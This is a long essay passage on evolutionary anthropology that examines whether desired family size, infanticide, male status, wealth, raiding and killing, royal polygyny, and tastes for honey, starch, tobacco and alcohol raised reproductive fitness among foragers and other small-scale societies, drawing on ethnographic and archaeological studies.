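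The number of children people want also varies widely between peoples. In *Gender norms and family planning amongst pastoralists in Kenya*, herders of both sexes said a woman should have between eight and fifteen children. One participant chose fifteen because it was the highest number offered. These answers come closer to passing the aim test than any of the Tsimane evidence, though wanting a large family is not quite the same as wanting descendants for their own sake. The herders also gave religious reasons, and neighbours used insulting names for women who had few children. A wife who has ten children to please God and avoid insults is seeking approval, which her community happens to give to women with many children.

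New ways of limiting births also didn't quickly reduce families to the size people said they wanted. Estrada reports that Tsimane women kept having nine children each even after access to contraception improved, and more of those children survived.

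## Infanticide among foragers

Parents in some foraging groups killed or abandoned many of their newborns, which birth counts do not show. Sotala takes this as evidence that people could limit their families long before the pill. But a mother may kill one baby to save another, so a high rate of infanticide need not mean that people put other goals ahead of descendants. The anthropologist Hrdy (2002) notes that scholars accept infanticide as part of our species' history but agree on little about its cause.

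### The counts

Daly and Wilson, in *Killing Children*, point out that anthropologists often describe when a society accepts infanticide but seldom record how often it happens. They call Bugos and McCarthy's (1984) study of the Ayoreo, who foraged in Bolivia, "the outstanding exception". It found that 54 of 141 births, or 38%, ended in infanticide. Ayoreo women usually had several brief affairs before they settled with one man, and they often buried a baby from an affair immediately after birth. A foraging group has only a few births a year, so a count of this size probably depends largely on what women remembered and were willing to tell.

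Lancy estimates that about one-fifth of Ache children were killed. Most of what is known about Ache deaths comes from Hill and Hurtado's interviews. In the forest, killing was the most common cause of death among unweaned babies. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) quotes some of the reasons people gave Hill and Hurtado. A man named Kuchingi said that his mother had killed his newborn brother because Kuchingi was still small and she wouldn't have had enough milk for both.

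Kuchingi himself later helped make such a decision. A woman named Pirajugi gave birth in camp to a small baby with very little hair. Her new husband, who was not the father, was away. No woman offered to hold the baby, and no man came forward to cut the cord. Kuchingi told the others to bury the child, saying it was defective and had no father, and warned Pirajugi that her husband would leave if she kept it. She said nothing, and an old woman dug the grave. Some of the women cried as the band walked on.

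The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed a couple three children, with no more than two of the same sex. Parents killed any baby beyond these limits at birth or left it in the forest, and they gave an economic reason. There is no count of how many babies were killed. Lancy, citing the anthropologist Charles Wagley, lists the Tapirapé among foragers and explains the rule by seasonal shortages, although they also grew crops. If couples had only three births and half of all children died before fifteen, they would have raised 1.5 children on average, and the population would have shrunk by a quarter each generation. So either the rule counted only living children or people often broke it.

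The most careful count comes from the Hiwi of Venezuela. For *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007), Hill, Hurtado and Walker collected family histories between 1985 and 1992. They estimated infant deaths from what people said about their own children and those of close relatives such as sisters, because people may forget the dead babies of more distant kin. The Hiwi killed about 12% of girls and 3% of boys in their first year, or roughly 19 girls and five boys out of 342 babies. With so few deaths, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the sexes.

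### When killing a newborn could raise fitness

Biologists were slow to study infanticide. In *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, Hrdy and Hausfater attribute this partly to people's horror of it and partly to sketchy early reports of it among langur monkeys and lions. Their volume, which also contains the Ayoreo study, examines what the killer might gain, which for a parent could come only through other children.

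The condition reverses Lack's rule for an extra chick. Let *p* be the chance that the baby will grow up if its mother keeps it. Let *L* be the number of other surviving children she can expect to lose by keeping it, counting both those already born and those she would have later. Killing the baby leaves her with more surviving children if

*p* < *L*

The effort she has already put into the pregnancy doesn't affect the answer, because she can't get it back. The invented figures below show how the answer depends on her situation.

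| Mother's situation | Baby's chance (*p*) | Loss among older children | Loss of later children | Total loss (*L*) | She has more survivors if she |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband; last child is four | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | keeps it |
| Husband; last child is still nursing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | kills it |
| The same, with a grandmother's help | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | keeps it |
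| No husband; aged 19, first baby | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | kills it |
| No husband; aged 42, last baby | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | keeps it |

If the 19-year-old keeps a baby, she will have fewer children later, because the baby delays her next pregnancy and may deter potential husbands. The 42-year-old will have no more children either way, so according to this account she should keep even a baby with poor prospects.

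The condition is hard to meet for an ordinary baby. Volk and Atkinson (2013) estimated that about 27% of infants in ancestral conditions died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty. An average newborn therefore had a slightly better than even chance of growing up, and killing it would increase the mother's fitness only if keeping it reduced her expected number of other surviving children by more than half a child. The studies of family size found much smaller reductions. If infanticide served fitness, the victims must therefore have been unusual babies or born at an unusually bad time.

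Ache bands moved camp almost every day. Hurtado, Hawkes and colleagues found that the women carried baskets weighing 15 kilograms on average, plus one or two children who together weighed up to 24 kilograms. A mother with a toddler on her shoulders and a baby in a sling could hardly have carried a third child.

Help also affects whether mothers abandon their newborns in other primates that share the care of their young. Natural History's *Mothers and Others* reports a study of captive cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys that usually bear twins. Mothers abandoned their newborns within 72 hours of birth 12% of the time if older offspring were there to help and 57% if nobody was. Hrdy told Nautilus that human mothers are also very sensitive to how much support they can expect, and that those who kill their babies often do so before they have begun to nurse and grow attached to them.

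A mother can respond to these conditions without thinking about how many descendants she will have. Quillette retells the case of Bahimi, a Yanomami woman from the Amazon, who killed a newborn boy because he would have competed for milk with her son Ariwari. She wept as she explained that she had had no choice. Her love for Ariwari was enough to make her do it, and such love may often have led mothers to the choice that left more survivors. Less tender motives may have had the same effect, since a woman who only wanted to avoid exhaustion would also be more likely to abandon a baby when nobody was there to help her.

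### The reasons people gave

Daly and Wilson compared the reasons recorded for infanticide in many small-scale societies. According to Quillette's summary, the most common was that the child was deformed or ill. Others were that the mother had conceived the child in adultery, was unmarried, or had borne twins. Most of these reasons fit the inequality. Illness and the lack of a father to bring meat both lower *p*. Twins are smaller than single babies and together need twice the milk.

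Adultery is a different case because the baby is as closely related to its mother as any other child of hers, so she has no reason of her own to value it less. Her husband does, since he would be feeding another man's child. If he threatens to leave, keeping the baby may deprive her older children of food, and killing it can then serve her fitness as well as his. Pirajugi was in much this position, and the inequality may have held for her only because her husband and the rest of the band had already refused to help.

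Stated reasons are also weak evidence of motives, because people tend to give reasons their neighbours accept. A mother who can't face another year of carrying a child may say that the baby looked sickly. The survey records the reasons people gave, but not how often those reasons were true.

### Cases that fit badly

The Lengua of Paraguay thought twins unlucky. According to the missionary Wilfrid Grubb, whom Quillette quotes, they generally killed both. Grubb thought there was some sense in this, because two babies were a great burden on a nomadic woman. But killing only the weaker one would have removed most of the burden and left her a child to raise.

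Orphans are a harder case. The Ache killed orphans, including healthy children well past infancy. A nine-year-old boy has survived the most dangerous years, and his death can't benefit his dead mother's fitness, though it might benefit his relatives'. A nephew counts half as much as a son toward an aunt's inclusive fitness, so if the boy has an 80% chance of growing up, killing him would raise hers only if feeding him would reduce her expected number of surviving children by more than 0.4. That is possible for a toddler in a hungry year but seems unlikely for a boy who can already find some of his own food. Unrelated band members would lose no fitness by his death and would have one fewer child asking for meat, so the killing could have served their fitness.

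Religion may have played a part too. According to an EBSCO reference entry, most Ache thought people who had been powerful or had died violently could harm the living after death, and they sometimes sacrificed small children to appease these spirits. People who killed for this reason wanted protection from something that doesn't exist, and the child's death brought them no descendants unless it happened to save food.

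The Beng of West Africa, who are farmers, killed babies for reasons that had even less to do with food. Before colonial rule, an old woman of the mother's clan would drown a baby born with a tooth, because the Beng took the tooth as an omen of tragedy. They also killed infants who walked or talked before their first tooth appeared, because they believed this prevented an elder's death. Such babies are rare, so the custom can't have killed many children, but nothing suggests that the victims were weak.

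Killing girls could have reduced parents' reproductive fitness much more. In 1931 Knud Rasmussen recorded that Netsilik Inuit parents in the Canadian Arctic had killed 38 girls out of 96 births. If about half of the babies were girls, the parents killed roughly four in five girls, leaving ten girls to 48 boys. If these children had grown up to marry only one another, the average woman would have had nearly five times as many children as the average man, because every child has one mother and one father. A daughter would therefore have given her parents far more grandchildren than a son.

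Several things could narrow that gap. Many boys would have died on the ice, and some men would have found wives elsewhere. The Netsilik also depended almost entirely on men for food, so a couple without a son to hunt for them might starve before they had finished raising their family. Still, these effects would have to be very large to make up for a fivefold difference. More likely, parents favored sons because they wanted hunters in the household, and had fewer grandchildren as a result, or Rasmussen's count was wrong.

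The preference for boys may have been widespread. *Infanticide* describes William Divale's survey of more than 600 small-scale societies, which consistently had more boys than girls under about fifteen. Divale attributed this to open killing of girls in many groups and to secret killing or neglect in others, where people usually denied it. The proposed explanation is that groups at war needed as many fighting men as possible. But this benefits the group, so Lack's objection to the naturalists applies here too. Parents who raised daughters while their neighbours raised warriors would have been protected as well, and would have had more grandchildren.

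Even if every killing reduced the parents' fitness, the rates limit the total loss. If the victims would have survived as often as other babies, without harming their siblings, infanticide left Ache parents with 20% fewer surviving children at Lancy's rate of one-fifth, and Ayoreo parents with 38% fewer. The real losses must have been smaller, because many victims were weak or fatherless and their mothers could conceive again sooner.

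### How far back the high rates go

The Ache, Ayoreo and Hiwi all live in lowland South America. Hill and colleagues report much lower rates of infanticide among African foragers, which they take as a sign of real cultural differences. Violence of all kinds caused about 55% of deaths among the Ache before peaceful contact with outsiders and about 30% among the Hiwi, but only 3–7% among the Hadza, the !Kung and the Agta.

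Hill and colleagues suspect that the violent groups better represent the Palaeolithic, because states had suppressed fighting in Africa before anthropologists began to count deaths. This may be true of warfare, but it is less convincing for infanticide, which a mother can carry out alone, out of sight of colonial officers. Among the Hiwi, the killing of baby girls did not fall after contact. It was about 11% before 1960 and 14% afterwards, according to the figures for causes of death, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Hiwi had also lost much of their land by then and often went hungry, so their recent rate may be higher than their ancestors' normal rate.

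A very high rate would also have been hard to sustain for thousands of years. If parents killed 38% of newborns and half of the rest died before fifteen, women would have needed about six and a half births each to replace the population. Ache women had more than that, but !Kung women had about five. Some Pleistocene groups may have killed as large a share of their newborns as the Ayoreo did, but an average that high for the whole species seems unlikely. Archaeologists can't settle the question directly, because the skeleton of a smothered newborn usually looks like that of one who died of fever.

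### Telling the two readings apart

The mother's age offers one test. If infanticide served fitness, young women should have killed more readily than older women in the same circumstances, because they had more future children to protect. If mothers mainly wanted to spare themselves work, a tired woman of 40 with five children should have been at least as ready to kill. The Ayoreo pattern somewhat favors the fitness explanation, since most of the killings happened before the mother had settled with a husband. But those women also had no help, so a baby would have been hardest to raise then, and mothers who only wanted to spare themselves work could have shown the same pattern.

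A better test would compare mothers who faced the same choice but decided differently. Suppose a researcher found 50 women who gave birth while an older child was still nursing, half of whom kept the baby. If those who killed the baby had at least as many surviving children at the end of their lives as those who kept it, the practice probably served fitness. But stronger women and those with more help may have been more likely to keep the baby. The researcher would therefore have to match the two groups on health, husbands and living grandmothers, and no forager study has recorded enough cases to do that.

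Missions and governments have since ended infanticide in many places. Comparing how many children women raised before and after the change can't reliably show whether infanticide had left them with fewer descendants. Missionaries usually brought food and medicine too, so more babies would have survived anyway.

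## Whether status, wealth, hunting and war brought more children

Decisions about births and newborns affect fitness directly. People also put a great deal of effort into winning respect, getting rich and taking revenge, which are less obviously connected to how many descendants they have. Steven Pinker assumed that status and wealth once brought more and healthier children. Anthropologists have checked this by ranking the men of many societies and counting their children.

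### Men's status in 33 societies

In the broadest survey, *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraceptives and modern medicine. The studies measured a man's status by his size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproduction ranged from his number of wives to how many of his children survived to a given age.

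The overall correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, it was about 0.30 in societies where some men had several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Neither the type of status nor the way people got their food made a clear difference. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for gardeners with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. It was higher for herders, at 0.29, but that figure came from only 15 results.

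Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested the idea that status mattered less to fitness before farming, since many foragers share food and resist anyone who tries to give orders. They found no support for it. If recent foragers are a fair guide, the link between status and number of children already existed before farming and did not change much after farming began, which fits the weak reading of the historical claim.

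Status also accounts for little of the variation in how many surviving children men have. The share is the square of the correlation, so it is about 4% at a correlation of 0.19 and about 9% at 0.30. Suppose the men of a village average four surviving children, and about two-thirds of them have between two and six. At a correlation of 0.19, a man with higher status than five-sixths of the others could expect about 4.4 children. If you picked two men at random, the one with higher status would have more surviving children only about 56% of the time.

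A weak correlation between status and number of children can still matter, because luck limits how strong it can be and small average differences add up over many generations. But most men who gained status could not have noticed any effect on the size of their families.

In other primates, high rank brings males much more mating success. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put the effect at 0.80, on a scale where that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The nearest human figure is 0.20, for mating success in polygynous societies. They suggest the effect is smaller in humans because people depend more on one another for food, can join forces against a bully, and leave women more choice.

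Estrada reports that among the Tsimane, high-status men had more surviving children mainly because they married younger wives and could recruit more allies. Also studying the Tsimane, Gurven and colleagues distinguish dominance, the ability to win a fight, from prestige, the respect a man earns through skill or character. Both were associated with more births within marriage and more affairs, but only prestige was associated with fewer child deaths. High-status men also had lower levels of a stress hormone and fewer respiratory illnesses. Status may have protected their health, or good health may have brought them both respect and children. If good health explains both, striving for status did less for fitness than the correlation suggests.

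As with the invented hunter, none of these figures can show that a man spent his effort in the best way or that he wanted children rather than respect.

### Hunting as display

Ache men hunted even though they could have got more calories by cutting palms. Hawkes proposed that such men hunt partly to show off. Hunters share large game so widely that a man's own family may get little more than the neighbours do, but everyone knows who killed it. According to von Rueden and Jaeggi, the most successful hunters attract more allies, more people to share food with, more lovers, and wives who are more fertile and productive.

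In 2004 the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith reviewed five peoples with good evidence: the Ache, the Hadza, the !Kung, the Meriam of the Torres Strait and the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia. In all five, the better hunters had more children than other men of their age. Smith thought the wide sharing of meat was some evidence against the idea that good hunters simply feed their own children better, but he couldn't rule it out. *Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality*, a later study of endurance athletes, also leaves open whether hunters gain from their prestige or from the meat.

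A man who keeps more of his meat should have more surviving children if the meat matters most, but he might do better to give it away if prestige matters more. Hadza men seem to respond to both. Von Rueden and Jaeggi describe a study in which Hadza men with a newborn in camp brought in more of the foods that people share less widely. Love for the baby would be enough to explain this, and researchers have not measured whether the adjustment was large enough to pass the optimum test.

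Men can also win wives without wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* describes games in which BaYaka foragers in central Africa chose whom to give gifts to. Men chosen more often were more likely to have more than one wife.

### Wealth

The best-known evidence on wealth comes from England. In *Survival of the Richest* (2006), the economic historians Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton used wills from 1585 to 1638, in which men often named their living children. The richest men in the sample left about twice as many children as the poorest. Because the economy was growing slowly, there weren't enough high positions for all the sons of the rich, and many ended up poorer than their fathers. Many poor men never made a will, so the wills provide little evidence about the bottom of society. Still, wealth clearly correlated with having more children in England at that time, though in many countries the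 relation later reversed.

The result doesn't hold everywhere, even within one region and century. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite evidence that men with land had more surviving children in a parish in nineteenth-century Sweden, but that wealth made little difference in communities in Finland. The Finns differed less in wealth to begin with.

Marriage rules also limit how many children wealth can bring. A rich man allowed only one wife can marry a younger woman and feed his children better, but he can't have more children than she can bear. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* compared 18 populations and found that the number of children varied more among men, relative to women, where men had several wives at once than where both sexes married only once. Among the polygynous Dogon, the number varied much more for men than for women, while on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific, where marriage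 was monogamous, the difference was not significant.

Herding gives rich men more opportunity to have several wives, because they can pay for them with cattle. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports that polygyny was the norm in 8 of 16 herding populations but only 2 of 25 foraging ones. Yet reproductive inequality among men did not vary strongly with how people got their food. The researchers suggest that norms favouring monogamy held inequality down where differences in wealth would otherwise have increased it.

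### Killers among the Yanomamo

Violence could also bring high standing, but at greater risk. The most disputed evidence is from the Yanomamo, the western branch of the Yanomami, who live by gardening and hunting in Venezuela and Brazil. A man who has taken part in a killing goes through a purification ritual and becomes an *unokai*. Chagnon (1988), in *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, counted the wives and children of 137 living *unokais* and 243 other men in 12 villages.

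| Estimated age | *Unokais* | Wives each | Children each | Other men | Wives each | Children each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 1.14 | 2.83 | 61 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 2.09 | 6.99 | 46 | 1.17 | 4.19 |
| All | 137 | 1.63 | 4.91 | 243 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

In the last row, killers have three times as many children as other men. Most of that gap is due to age, since over half of the killers were past 40 and about a third of the other men were under 25. Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, points out that Chagnon later repeated the threefold figure as if it compared men of the same age. When Ferguson left out the youngest group and adjusted for the remaining age differences, killers had 61% more children.

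Chagnon argued that killers had more children because they found wives more easily, both by taking women from other men and by being more attractive as husbands in arranged marriages. Among older men, killers had about as many children per current wife as other men did, which fits this explanation. However, the table includes some children who had died, so it doesn't count only surviving offspring.

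Even the 61% may be too high. Within each age group, the killers may have been older on average than the other men and so had more time to have children. The anthropologist Douglas Fry made this argument in a 2008 online exchange with Chagnon, which appears in *The discussion* (2011) on the blog natural born nonkillers. He noted that the oldest group covered about 33 years. By his calculations, correcting for age alone removed 56% of the original advantage, and under other plausible assumptions, correcting for both age and the large families of headmen removed all of it. Chagnon replied that he could only estimate ages, because the Yanomamo don't count them in years, but that large differences within the groups were unlikely.

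Ferguson reduced the 61% advantage by 80%, the middle of Fry's range, and got about 13%. This seems to correct for age twice, because Fry started from the original figures and the 61% already allows for most of the age difference. The true advantage is probably between 13% and 61%, but only a count with more accurate ages could settle it.

All the headmen in the study were killers, and headmen tend to have more wives than other men. When Chagnon removed 13 headmen, the killers' advantage remained statistically significant except among men aged 31 to 40. Ferguson thinks including the headmen distorts the result, but *Yanomami Warfare*, on the blog Traditions of Conflict, objects that removing them could bias it the opposite way. If killing helps a man become headman, the wives he gains as headman are part of the reward for killing.

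Chagnon's table also leaves out dead fathers. About 30% of adult men's deaths in the region were violent, so some men may have become killers and died before they could have many children. Suppose all non-killers lived past 40 and averaged 4.19 children, while some killers died in their thirties with an average of 2.83. On Chagnon's figures, about two-thirds of killers would have to die that young to cancel the killers' advantage. If surviving killers really had only 13% more children than non-killers, about three in ten would be enough.

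It is uncertain whether killers died young. Chagnon had records of 15 recent killings. Four of the victims were women and nine were men under 30, and he thought few of those men had ever killed anyone. Ferguson counted eight war leaders, six of whom died in war. Both samples are tiny. Ferguson also quotes the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa as saying that raiders tried above all to hit men who had already killed. Living killers had more wives and children than other living men, but nobody knows whether a boy who set out to become a killer could expect more children than one who didn't.

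### The Waorani and the Nyangatom

The Waorani of Ecuador, who forage and grow manioc, were even more violent than the Yanomamo. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), the anthropologist Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues interviewed 121 elders and compiled complete raiding histories for 95 warriors. They report that more aggressive warriors did worse on measures of reproductive success than milder ones. According to Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*, the fiercest men had no more wives or children than others, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

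Beckerman and his colleagues suggest that the timing of raids explains the difference. The Yanomamo had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani had no such intervals, and might kill over something that happened in their grandparents' time. The Yanomamo population had been growing for two centuries, but Beckerman thought the Waorani were well on their way to wiping themselves out when peaceful contact with outsiders began in 1958.

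Another possible explanation for the Waorani result is that losing children made some men fierce, because a man whose children had died in a raid had more deaths to avenge. The wish for revenge would then have reduced their fitness less than the comparison suggests. Still, it brought them no visible gain in wives or births to make up for the danger.

The Nyangatom, who herd livestock on the border between Ethiopia and South Sudan, raid mainly to capture animals. Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* (2015), studied 120 Nyangatom men. Over three years, the 91 younger men averaged about three stealth raids each, in which small groups tried to steal animals without a fight. Those who raided more had no more wives or children than others of their age. Among the 29 elders, however, the 11 whom other old men remembered as prolific raiders had more wives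 and children than the rest.

This delay probably comes from the rules about cattle. A wife costs more than 30 cattle, and sometimes as many as 100. In two-thirds of the raids for which Glowacki had records, the raider gave all the animals he captured to male relatives on his father's side, usually under pressure. In return he gained a claim on their herds, which he could use years later to pay for a second or third wife. A young man would therefore wait a long time for his raids to bring him more children, if they ever did.

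The Nyangatom evidence is thin. Information on children was available for only 24 elders, and old men may be more likely to remember a man with a large family as a great raider. The sample of elders excludes raiders killed in their youth, just as Chagnon's table excludes the dead. Frequent raiders also tended to have fathers with several wives. Glowacki and Wrangham think captured cattle may have paid for some of the raiders' marriages, but sons of rich fathers might have had more wives even without raiding. Men who led large battle raids, which were more dangerous, had no significant advantage.

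Glowacki and Wrangham conclude that warriors in small-scale wars tend to have more children, but the Waorani show that this depends on the circumstances. Yanomamo and Waorani men both raided for revenge, and probably felt much the same anger when someone killed their relatives. That anger may have helped a man have more children where fighting paused long enough for him to raise a family, but it probably left him with fewer where fighting never stopped. Neither contraceptives nor modern drugs caused this difference. Among the Waorani, the wish for revenge appears not even to have correlated with having more children.

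These wars may not be typical of the distant past. Ferguson argues that the Yanomami fought mostly over access to steel tools and other Western goods, and that slave raids and epidemics had already transformed their society. If he is right, Chagnon measured the rewards of killing in an unusually disrupted period. Ferguson's argument doesn't alter the comparison with the Waorani, but it makes the Yanomami a poor guide to how fighting affected fitness in the Stone Age.

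Why men join raids is a separate question from whether raiding brings them more children. Like Irons, Chagnon assumed only that people strive for what their culture values. Some men who dropped out of raids admitted to him that they were frightened. A man who often dropped out was mocked as a coward, and other men began to pursue his wife. A man might join a raid to avoid this treatment even if he would have preferred that nobody raided. In 1987 a young Yanomamo man who had learned about police and laws in a town excitedly told Chagnon that he had asked the territorial governor to provide them for his people, so that they could stop fighting.

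His request suggests that Yanomamo men may have been in the same position as Sotala's competing trees. Fierce men had larger families than mild ones, but if all the men had stopped fighting, the average man might have raised more children. No man could end the fighting just by staying home himself, so joining the raids could still have been his best choice.

### Rulers

Rulers of large states could use their power to father far more children than any village headman. Chagnon recorded a Yanomamo man who had 43 children by 11 wives. Moulay Ismail, the sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is traditionally credited with 888 children, though historians can't verify the exact number. *Evolved but Not Fixed*, a review of research on gender roles, reports that men's reproduction was more unequal in more stratified societies, including ancient agricultural ones.

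Genetic studies provide more evidence. A man inherits his Y chromosome from his father, so a chromosome shared by unusually many men suggests that one male line had many sons. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite research that links common Y-chromosome lineages to powerful rulers such as Genghis Khan. Nobody has tested Genghis Khan's remains, so his link to the lineage is an inference. They also cite evidence that dominant men's lines did not usually spread this widely. A ruler's great-grandsons may lose the throne and have families of ordinary size.

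Such extreme cases hardly affect the averages for farming societies, because very few men were rulers. They are more useful for testing what people wanted when they had almost unlimited means. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question of what such people wanted with its remark about tyrants, but some rulers had hundreds of children and others had very few. Augustus, who ruled Rome for more than forty years, had one daughter and no sons, though he could easily have had children with other women.

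The Ottoman sultans are a better test, because their customs made them choose between more children and an orderly succession. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, a sultan usually stopped sleeping with a concubine once she had borne him a son. This served the politics of the dynasty, because each prince then had a mother who could devote herself to his claim to the throne. A sultan who wanted as many descendants as possible would have kept having children with women he knew to be fertile.

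Those politics could also undo the reproductive success of a man with many children. When Murad III died in 1595 he left twenty sons, and the eldest, Mehmed III, had the other nineteen strangled so that none could challenge him. By the number of children he left, Murad was one of the most successful fathers of his century, but within days only one of his sons was still alive to have children. Mehmed lost the nieces and nephews he would have had through his half-brothers, but he may have protected his own life and his children's. An Ottoman prince had good reason to fear his brothers, so the killings don't show that Mehmed cared more about power than about his own descendants.

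Like the king with thirty surviving children, many sultans therefore pass the correlation test but fail the optimum test. Their custom of having one son with each concubine also counts against the idea that they valued descendants above everything else. It doesn't show that they were indifferent to children, since they needed at least one healthy heir.

### Women's striving

Almost all of this evidence concerns men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi included no measures of women's status in their survey, and they describe its variation between societies as an open field for research. Women in non-industrial societies often help settle disputes and make community decisions, particularly where people inherit through the mother's line. Gurven and colleagues consider Tsimane women's competition for status less open than men's but just as important.

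A man can have more children by marrying a second wife, but a second husband doesn't let a woman have more pregnancies at once. If high standing raises a woman's fitness, it must do so in other ways, such as through an earlier marriage, more food or more help with her children. Some effects may appear only when her children grow up. Nyangatom families, for example, sometimes let the sons of a first wife marry before their older half-brothers by later wives.

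Few researchers have ranked women by hunting returns or enemies killed, so the usual measures would miss much of this. A better measure might be how many neighbours a woman can ask to feed her children when she is ill. Researchers could compare that number with how many of her children grow up, after allowing for her age, her health and her husband's standing.

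## Sweet food, drugs and the turn to farming

Appetite is a common example of a motive that served people well until recently, and Soares and Pinker both cite the taste for sweet food. But some foragers ruined their teeth on wild food, which suggests that appetite could mislead people before factories began to process food. Researchers have hardly ever measured whether this damage also lowered the foragers' fitness.

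### Honey

Honey is the most energy-dense natural food. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2014), in *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution*, report that virtually all foragers in warm climates eat it. Hadza men and women both rank it as their favourite food, and they collect seven kinds. Women usually take honey from near the ground, while men often climb tall baobab trees to raid the largest hives of stinging bees.

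Honey is also a large part of some diets. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters*, it makes up 15% of the Hadza diet and up to 80% of the Efe diet, and can provide an Ache forager with more than 1,100 calories a day.

The taste for sweetness is far older than farming. *Honey-collecting in prehistoric West Africa from 3500 years ago* mentions rock art of bees and honey from Spain, India, Australia and southern Africa, some of it 40,000 years old. Chimpanzees raid hives too. *Earliest evidence of caries lesion in hominids* links the decayed tooth of a European ape that lived more than 11 million years ago to a sugar-rich diet.

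Honey may harm Hadza teeth. Crittenden, Sorrentino and colleagues examined 75 Hadza adults for *Oral health in transition* (2017). A third lived in the bush, mostly on wild food, a third lived in villages, mostly on farmed food, and the rest moved between the two. A dentist scored photographs of their teeth without knowing who lived where. Men in the bush had the worst teeth of all, which would be surprising if farming were what ruins teeth. They had more decay than village men, though village women had more than women in the bush.

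Crittenden and colleagues think honey is the likely reason. Men in the bush eat more of it than women do, and they also chew the comb, so the wax may hold sugar against their teeth for hours. But these men also smoke more than women and use their teeth to straighten arrows. The comparison is also small, with 13 men in the bush and six in the villages.

The study didn't count surviving children, so it doesn't show that honey reduced their number. Honey probably helped some children survive. Hadza mothers wean their children on it, according to *The sweetness of human evolution* (2012), a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing. Even with a sore jaw, a man who brings home several thousand calories of honey may well have higher reproductive fitness than a man with perfect teeth who leaves the hive alone.

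Men don't bring all the honey home, though. Berbesque, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *Eat First, Share Later*, report that honey made up 85% of the calories Hadza men ate while out of camp, so a man who returned with nothing had not necessarily gone hungry. Eating while he was out may have deprived his children of a meal, or it may have given him the strength to keep hunting for them. *Sex differences in Hadza eating frequency by food type* found that men eat better food and women eat more often, but it left open which pattern does more to keep people fertile.

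### Acorns at Taforalt

The worst teeth known from before farming come from a cave at Taforalt in Morocco, where foragers buried their dead between about 15,000 and 13,700 years ago. *Earliest evidence for caries and exploitation of starchy plant foods* (2014), by Louise Humphrey and colleagues, reports decay in 51.2% of the adults' teeth, a rate comparable to that of modern industrial populations who eat refined sugar and processed cereals. According to London's Natural History Museum, where Humphrey works, only three of the 52 adults had no cavities. Many also had abscesses and would often have had toothache.

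Humphrey and her colleagues blame wild plants rich in starch and sugar, mainly acorns and pine nuts. Chemical evidence supports their explanation. In *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food*, Moubtahij, McCormack and colleagues (2024) measured forms of zinc and nitrogen in the teeth and bones. The proportions of these forms differ between plant-eaters and meat-eaters. They estimate that plants made up about half of the diet.

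Taforalt was unusual. Crittenden and colleagues cite a finding that only about 2% of the Palaeolithic and Mesolithic populations studied had any tooth decay, although they also list foragers in Sicily, Portugal and Mexico whose teeth decayed from eating figs, honey or cactus. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* urges caution about reports of heavy decay before farming, because a hole in an ancient tooth can have other causes. That is a good reason to doubt an isolated case, but a weaker reason to doubt the decay at Taforalt, where dozens of people had bad teeth and there is separate evidence of a starchy diet.

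People at Taforalt had grinding stones, and Humphrey thinks they may have boiled the acorns or made them into flour, which would have made them stickier. A defender of the late date could therefore count these acorns as processed food, but that would mean the problem began with grinding and cooking, thousands of years before the first farms.

No one knows whether eating acorns reduced the number of children who survived to adulthood. An untreated abscess can kill, and constant pain might keep a parent from working. But without acorns, a family might have starved in winter. Judging by the animal bones, people hunted wild sheep and gazelle mainly in spring and early summer, while acorns ripen in autumn and keep well. So although acorns clearly went with poor health at Taforalt, they could easily have raised fitness.

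### Tobacco, alcohol and parasites

Drugs are harder to reconcile with the view that early appetites served fitness, because they provide almost no nourishment. The earliest known sign of tobacco use is four charred seeds from a hearth in Utah about 12,300 years old, which Daron Duke and his colleagues described in 2021. Scientific American's *Mammoths Roamed when Humans Started Using Tobacco at Least 12,300 Years Ago* explains why they think people brought the seeds there. Tobacco didn't grow in the surrounding marsh, so it is unlikely to have been fuel. The seeds are also unlikely to have come from the stomachs of the ducks the campers ate, which contained mostly pondweed. Duke suggests that people smoked or sucked the tobacco, but he doesn't know which. Four seeds can't show how often anyone used it or whether it harmed them.

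Some archaeologists think that foragers at Raqefet Cave in Israel brewed beer about 13,000 years ago, though others dispute their interpretation of the residues. The evidence is firmer for Jiahu in China, where people made a fermented drink from rice, honey and fruit about 9,000 years ago. Heavy drinking in pregnancy can damage a baby, so alcohol could plausibly have reduced reproductive fitness, but nobody can compare how many surviving children early drinkers and abstainers had.

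Many people in East Asia carry a gene variant that makes their bodies turn alcohol rapidly into a toxic by-product, which can make drinking unpleasant. Some geneticists think selection favoured the variant after people began to grow rice, possibly because carriers drank less and raised more children. If that is why it spread, drinking reduced people's reproductive fitness long before modern technology. But the variant could also have spread for another reason, such as protection against infection.

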